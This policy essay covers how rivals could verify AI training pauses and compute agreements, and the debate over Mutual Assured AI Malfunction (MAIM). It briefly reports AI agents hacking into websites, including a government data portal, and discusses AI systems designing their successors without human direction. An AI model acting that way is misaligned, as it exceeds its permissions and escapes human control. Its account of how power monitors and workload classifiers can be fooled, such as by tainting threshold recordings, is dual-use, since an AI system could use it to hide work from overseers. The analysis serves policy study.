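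Rivals' ability to tell how a company is using its computers matters when that company promises restraint. In 2026 AI developers announced pauses in training, and some pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Suppose a company says it has paused training its newest model for two weeks. Its competitors can confirm that it hasn't released the model, but it might not have done so even if training had continued. They can't learn much by watching the data center either, because the company would probably use the freed chips for experiments or inference.

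A pause in reinforcement learning would be especially hard to confirm, because most of the chips might be doing inference before, during and after it. The cloud company that owns the chips might know about the pause, and many employees would. Most competitors would have to rely on a leak or trust the announcement.

An evaluator inside the laboratory could do better by reading the records of what each cluster ran and questioning the staff. Scher proposes full-time auditors at the organizations most likely to break an agreement, and notes that regulators have kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors have a regulator's authority, while an evaluator invited by a company may see only what the company chooses to show.

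The evaluator's task would determine what a competitor could conclude. Someone who tests a finished model for dangerous abilities might not know whether another run has started. To confirm a pause, the evaluator would need to see the records for all the company's clusters, including rented ones, and be free to report a violation without the company's approval. The competitor would also have to trust the evaluator.

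### Following one run through the checks

Baker and colleagues describe what rivals could verify if they agreed to cooperate. Inspectors would check that rivals carried out their declared work as described and that the resulting models passed any agreed tests. They would also check that known data centers were used for nothing else and that nobody was using a hidden facility.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s for 145 days. Inspectors could start by visiting the site, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but it establishes only how much computing the site can do.

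The chips could keep a protected record of their work. This would reveal the most, but the other side would have to trust the chips' designers and manufacturers, and might insist on replacing older chips. Separate devices could instead copy the data passing between chips and check that it fits the declared run.

A simpler version would monitor only the data entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record a timestamped fingerprint of all this traffic. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and any change to the data changes the code. Inspectors could later ask the developer to show that its declared work produced matching traffic. The developer would not have to hand over the data in advance, but could not alter it afterwards without detection.

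Inspectors could also repeat part of the run. Say that the developer saves a copy of the model 10,000 times, about once every 21 minutes. The inspectors pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the developer faked a share *f* of the intervals, the chance of picking at least one fake in *k* tries is

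1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 5% of the training intervals are fake, repeating 60 chosen at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding one. Repeating that many would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 87 days. The inspectors would also have to allow for small differences between repetitions even when nothing was faked, and to recognize code or data that the developer had designed to fool them.

Repeating the declared work doesn't rule out other work on the same chips, so the inspectors would also measure power. This turns out to be a weak limit by itself. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied, and the developer controls all of these. If we ignore the energy for cooling and other overheads, the most hidden work that the meter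 could miss is

(*h* − *l*) × *D* / *c*,

where *D* is the amount of declared work, *h* and *l* are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy cost of a hidden one. If *D* is 100, *h* is 1.4, *l* is 1 and *c* is 0.8, the developer could hide 50 operations for every 100 it declared. If repeating the work showed that *h* was only 1.05, it could hide about 6.

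Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips show a similar improvement:

| What the inspectors have | Hidden work they could miss, as a share of the machine's full capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116% |
| Power readings alone, with a schedule built to hide work | At least 41% |
| Power readings, repeated work and the tightest other restrictions | 5.9% |

The first figure is above 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. Over 145 days, even 5.9% of a large cluster amounts to more than eight days of the whole cluster's time, enough to repeat the initial training of DeepSeek-R1-0528 about ten times. The inspectors could rule out a second run as large as the declared one, but not a much smaller run that might still produce a capable model.

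A classifier might catch some of what the energy total misses. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) recorded the power signature of permitted work on one H200, then monitored the chip for anything different. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour.

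The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of disguised training altogether. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no warning. They would need to control what the chips were doing during the recording that sets the threshold, as well as during the run.

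While these measurements continued, inspectors could interview the engineers separately and compare their accounts with the declaration. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence agencies might report work that the declaration left out, including work at other sites.

| Layer proposed by Baker and colleagues | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some are already common, but rivals would need designs that both sides had examined |
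| Network taps | Needs suitable devices, methods of analysis and computers that both sides trust |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and defenses against faked data |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to set up, but uncertain against a determined state |
| Interviews | Ready, but staff may lie |
| National intelligence | Already in use, but others find it hard to check |

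Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also predicts that most methods will need years of research. But it suggests that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that developers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years.

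Access may be harder to obtain. An inspector who can confirm what a cluster is training may also learn how to copy the model or attack the site. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control. Even a right to inspect may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but according to Scher no country has ever demanded one.

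## Would detecting each other's training runs prevent or provoke a confrontation?

A government that detects a rival's large data center but can't tell what the rival is training there has to decide whether to act. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed an answer called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close.

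Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), monitoring a rival's computing could deter the rival or trigger an attack on it, so mistakes about a rival's data centers would matter much more than they do now.

### What states would watch for, and what they would do

The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that alone controlled it might develop weapons so much faster than its rivals that even their nuclear forces no longer protected them, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either risk would give rivals reason to stop a state from building it, and a state that expects them to do so has less reason to begin.

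Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. A state would watch a rival's chips, computing power, data centers and the activities of its AI scientists to learn whether the rival is approaching one.

If the state detected a dangerous project, it would respond in steps. It could begin by secretly degrading a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a gradual response gives the rival chances to back down. MIRI favors stopping the development of advanced AI much earlier.

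The proposal includes several safeguards against mistaken or excessive attacks. States would tell each other how they would respond to particular activities, and would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only serve consumers. They would build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone.

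### Can a rival see that someone has crossed the line?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable guides to AI progress. A new algorithm, model design or way of learning from less data could matter as much, and satellites can't detect any of these. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 as an example.

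A recursion might be even harder to recognize. Hendrycks has said it would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. But thousands of AI systems doing research would spend much of their time running inference and small experiments, so their data center would look much like one that serves customers when seen from outside. A satellite could not show whether people had stopped directing the research.

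There may also be no clear moment when a developer crosses the line. MIRI expects AI to take over research gradually, with no single step that seems to justify an attack. Developers themselves can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can make a model more capable after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge a developer's progress and its models' capabilities from a distance.

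*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by bringing down the US power grid.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because a power grid failure is obvious. Washington would know that something had happened and would only have to decide whether it was serious enough to warrant a response. Under MAIM, a government might have poor evidence of what its rival was doing as well as a vague threshold for responding.

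Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks and inspections to clarify over time which actions would trigger sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state doesn't know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary data centers or other industry, until the rival let inspectors in. MIRI expects states to resist this as blackmail.

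Until inspections begin, much of the evidence has to come from spies, and Arnold argues that spying can escalate the rivalry. A spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to catch up, so the rival can't tell monitoring from theft. The United States and the Soviet Union came to tolerate each other's satellites, but it is unclear whether the United States and China would tolerate spies inside their AI laboratories.

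Spying doesn't always end diplomacy. In November 2026, a scandal over alleged Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive broke shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the two did not discuss the allegations, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two governments might react more strongly if each believed its survival depended on the secrets at stake.

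### How long would a government have?

Even a recognizable project might move too fast for a rival to stop it. Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough before anyone outside clearly understood it. Each government might then expect an attack from a rival that suspected it of being close to superintelligence, and conclude that it should attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. Some critics think it might take only days or weeks. The dispute is hard to settle in advance because a fully autonomous recursion would be unlike any research that governments have watched.

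Whether a government has time to sabotage an ordinary training run depends heavily on the size of the site. Suppose it needs a month to notice something suspicious, another to confirm it and a third to prepare the sabotage. It could interrupt a 145-day run on 100,000 H100s with nearly two months to spare. But one of the largest sites of 2026 could finish the same run in less than three weeks, before the government had noticed anything.

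The government would still know roughly what the site could do. If it can't react during a run, it may feel that it has to decide whether to attack the site based on that capability, while guessing what the site is being used for.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might prove too close to superintelligence to serve as the line. Inspections could then help states commit to earlier limits. MIRI wants to start with earlier limits, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers, because these are easier to monitor. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to about where a workable line might be. They differ over how much AI development to restrict, since MIRI would forestall advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM is meant to let most AI development continue.

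Arnold also worries that AI development is spread over too many places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, some with several sites. China's laboratories are harder to infiltrate, though several of its companies publish their models. The MAIM paper suggests that AI could help with inspections once development needs less centralization, but Arnold replies that such tools may not exist in time. For now, the spread mainly makes it harder to track ideas, because the largest training runs still need sites that satellites can find.

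### Would sabotage stop the project?

Deterrence by denial means making a rival expect that its project will fail. MIRI doubts that sabotage can create that expectation. Developers monitor training closely, so they might notice interference early and restore the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

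If an attack at the start of a 145-day training run destroyed 11% of the chips, and the rest kept working normally, the run would take about 18 days longer. To delay it by a year, the attackers would have to destroy about 72% of the chips and prevent their owner from replacing them.

MIRI also draws on exercises in which people play out an AI race between the United States and China. Players often sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. According to the essay, even physical strikes had not halted AI development in any game observed so far, though the sample is small.

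Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that most laboratories have poor security, that the largest data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If so, destroyed chips would be slow to replace. But they too hope for a delay of some years, during which states could agree on better verification. MIRI's evidence counts more against the claim that sabotage would stop a rival than against the claim that it would buy time.

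Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different doubt. A state that halts its AI program loses the program, and so does a state whose rival sabotages it. Since the costs are about the same, it may as well try. Let *G* be what the state gains if it succeeds, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *K* what it loses from sabotage beyond the project itself. Leaving out the money it spends on the attempt, the state gains by trying whenever

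(1 − *q*)*G* > *qK*.

If *K* is zero, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. To deter the state, *K* has to be at least a ninth of *G* if sabotage works 90% of the time, and at least as large as *G* if it works half the time.

A deterrer can raise *K* by threatening punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need such threats, and warns that they carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

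Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a gentler solution, aiming the threat at especially risky methods such as a recursion. A state could then obey and keep the rest of its AI industry. If sabotage would damage that industry too, *K* is already substantial, and the state would lose more from an attack than from halting.

This answers Rehman and colleagues well, but it makes MIRI's objection harder to address. A limit that outsiders can easily check, such as one on large data centers, covers so much that obeying it could be nearly as damaging as being attacked. A ban on recursion would be less damaging to obey, but outsiders would struggle to check it. Neither side has shown how to set a limit that does little damage to those who obey it and is also easy to monitor from outside.

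### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. In their view, states would attack each other's projects even without MAIM, which would at least provide warnings, escalation steps and agreed red lines.

Much depends on whether states would attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that some critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (written with Oscar Delaney), doubt governments would have the foresight to take such aggressive measures. MIRI observed in April 2025 that, apart from export controls, there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. If governments are not otherwise inclined to attack, a doctrine of sabotage could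 encourage them to act on weak evidence.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defense against a bid for total power. Settling this argument would do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a government that thinks its data center is part of a civilian industry will see an attack on it as aggression, even if the attacker believes it is self-defense.

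Hendrycks and Khoja argue that milder sabotage can reveal a rival's intentions. They say that if the rival refuses to negotiate and hardens its data centers, this amply confirms that it is belligerent. But a peaceful state would probably also protect its data centers after being sabotaged. Suppose a government sees a 25% chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance. If such a rival would harden its sites 95% of the time and a peaceful one 80% of the time, seeing the sites hardened should raise the estimate only to 28%.

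### A chip stockpile that looks like a bid for dominance

Arnold gives an example of how a mistaken attack might begin. The United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States starts its sabotage, and China may retaliate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington initially sees a 10% chance that China is making a bid for dominance. A country making such a bid would have a 90% chance of stockpiling chips, and a peaceful one a 30% chance, so detecting a stockpile should raise Washington's estimate to 25%. If Washington is so worried about missing a real bid that it will sabotage a rival whenever its estimate is above 20%, it will sabotage China even though it still thinks China is probably peaceful.

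Better evidence about the chips' purpose would usually prevent this mistake. Washington might learn, for example, that the chips were going to many cities and serving ordinary customers. If it could identify the purpose correctly nine times in ten, evidence of a cloud service would lower its estimate of the probability of a bid to about 4%, and evidence of a bid would raise it to 75%.

China is watching the United States too. Let it start with the same beliefs and the same threshold:

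| What the two governments can detect | Chance of at least one mistaken attack if both are peaceful | Chance that a real bid goes unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect a stockpile and usually its purpose | 6% | 19% |
| Both detect a stockpile but not its purpose | 51% | 10% |
| Neither detects anything | 0% | 100% |
| One detects the purpose, the other only the stockpile | 32% | 19% or 10%, depending on who makes the bid |
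| One detects the purpose, the other nothing | 3% | 19% or 100%, depending on who makes the bid |

The danger is greatest when both governments can detect each other's chips but neither can tell what they are being used for, because each then knows just enough to be alarmed. When only one government can tell, nearly all the risk of a mistaken attack comes from the other, so the better-informed government has a reason to show its rival what its own chips are doing.

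Two governments that detect nothing stay calm here only because they start with an estimate of 10%. If they assumed that a rival's best work was hidden and started at 25%, each would attack without any evidence. A government that could identify the chips' purpose would be safer even if it started at 25%. Detecting a stockpile of chips would raise its estimate to 50%, but evidence that they were for a cloud service would then lower it to 10%.

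Chips alone are probably less alarming in practice than in Arnold's example, because peaceful countries buy huge numbers of them. If peaceful countries were as likely to stockpile chips as countries making a bid, rivals could not use a stockpile to tell them apart. American companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, and that has not led China to bomb their data centers. A rarer event, such as a large number of chips disappearing from known sites, would be more likely to cause a false alarm.

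MAIM's gradual steps also affect how much evidence a government would want before acting. The 20% threshold makes sense if a mistaken attack does a quarter as much harm as a justified one prevents. If a mistaken act of small, secret sabotage does only a tenth as much harm as a justified one prevents, sabotage seems worth trying at any estimate above about 9%. Because governments would act on weaker evidence, milder steps are likely to make mistakes more common, though each would be less destructive.

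### What carries over from submarines and missile warning

The most obvious difference from missile warning is that leaders have only minutes to judge a warning, whereas a large training run can last for months. A government could use that time to look again, question a defector or ask its rival for an explanation.

But extra time helps only if better evidence arrives. In 1983, Petrov knew that radar would soon show whether the missiles were real. A government watching a data center might wait three months and still not know what was running inside. It also cannot calculate when a recursion would succeed, the way a radar crew can calculate when a missile will land, so it may grow more anxious as it waits.

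Waiting is also less safe under MAIM. A country with a second-strike force can wait when it doubts an alarm, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference, comparing MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program and objecting to critics who judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Their objection is fair as a point about deterrence, but it doesn't address the danger of false alarms, since a government that thinks it must act early will have to act on less evidence.

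In other ways, finding a data center is less dangerous than finding a missile submarine. Like a missile silo, a data center stays in one place, but a country that loses one can still retaliate with its nuclear weapons, and it may have copies of the model elsewhere. Its leaders would feel little pressure to fire their missiles just because a rival had located their data center. The pressure would grow if they believed the rival's own AI project would soon make those missiles useless.

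Posen's concern about attack submarines and missile submarines sharing the same waters applies more directly. Training and inference can share a building, as can civilian and military users. An attack meant to stop a single training run might shut down services the attacker didn't know about, and the owner could interpret the damage as the start of a wider war. Putting data centers far from cities would protect city residents from the attack itself, but people who depend on the computers could still lose those services.

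Attribution may be harder than it is at sea. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not require it, because the fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would sabotage it. But a wrong attribution could easily start an accidental conflict. Large training runs often break down without any sabotage, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a faulty cable, or blame China for something Russia did.

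Monitors could learn to recognize ordinary failures, but the operators of a new AI monitoring system would start without that experience. They might trust its alarms too readily, as Podvig feared would happen with early-warning systems.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country resilient enough to withstand a rival's advance in artificial general intelligence (AGI), instead of relying on sabotage to prevent it. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

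Resilience would make false alarms less dangerous, because a government that could survive being wrong for a while would have less reason to act on weak evidence. But it partly conflicts with MAIM, under which states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. MAIM treats data centers somewhat as nuclear strategists treated cities, whose vulnerability was supposed to make governments cautious. Protecting data centers would make them more like missile submarines, which are hard to attack.

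The case for resilience depends on how large an advantage superintelligence would bring. Protecting power grids, hospitals and military networks might be enough against a rival a year ahead, but it would not be enough against one that could quickly develop the overwhelming weapons that Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

### What Washington and Beijing have set up

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not so far agreed to inspections of each other's data centers. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly the same except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The governments also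 promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The governments were still setting up the channel, which would let each promptly warn the other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

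The channel could help most when an AI system does something its owner did not intend. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warns that similar agents might get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a breach was not a deliberate attack.

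A government in that position would have good reason to tell the truth, and could send evidence the other side could check, such as records of what the agents had done. The channel would be less useful for explaining a chip stockpile. China could say its chips were for a cloud service, but it would say the same if it were making a bid for dominance.

Secret sabotage would also make the channel less credible. A state that had sabotaged a rival's training run could blame the damage on runaway agents. If both governments took the covert steps that MAIM describes, each would have reason to doubt a genuine warning.

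Nobody has publicly explained what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Warnings also fail if they don't reach the people who need them, as happened with the American message about depth charges in 1962 and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995.

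The governments may not know about the incidents. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies does not require it either. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise.

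Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, reports that China's foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems. In 2024, Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

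Keeping people involved could help if a warning system made a mistake, as one did in 1983. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also would not stop a person from mistakenly ordering an attack on a data center.

On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. None of the agreements announced by late November gave either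 government a way to check what the other was training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.
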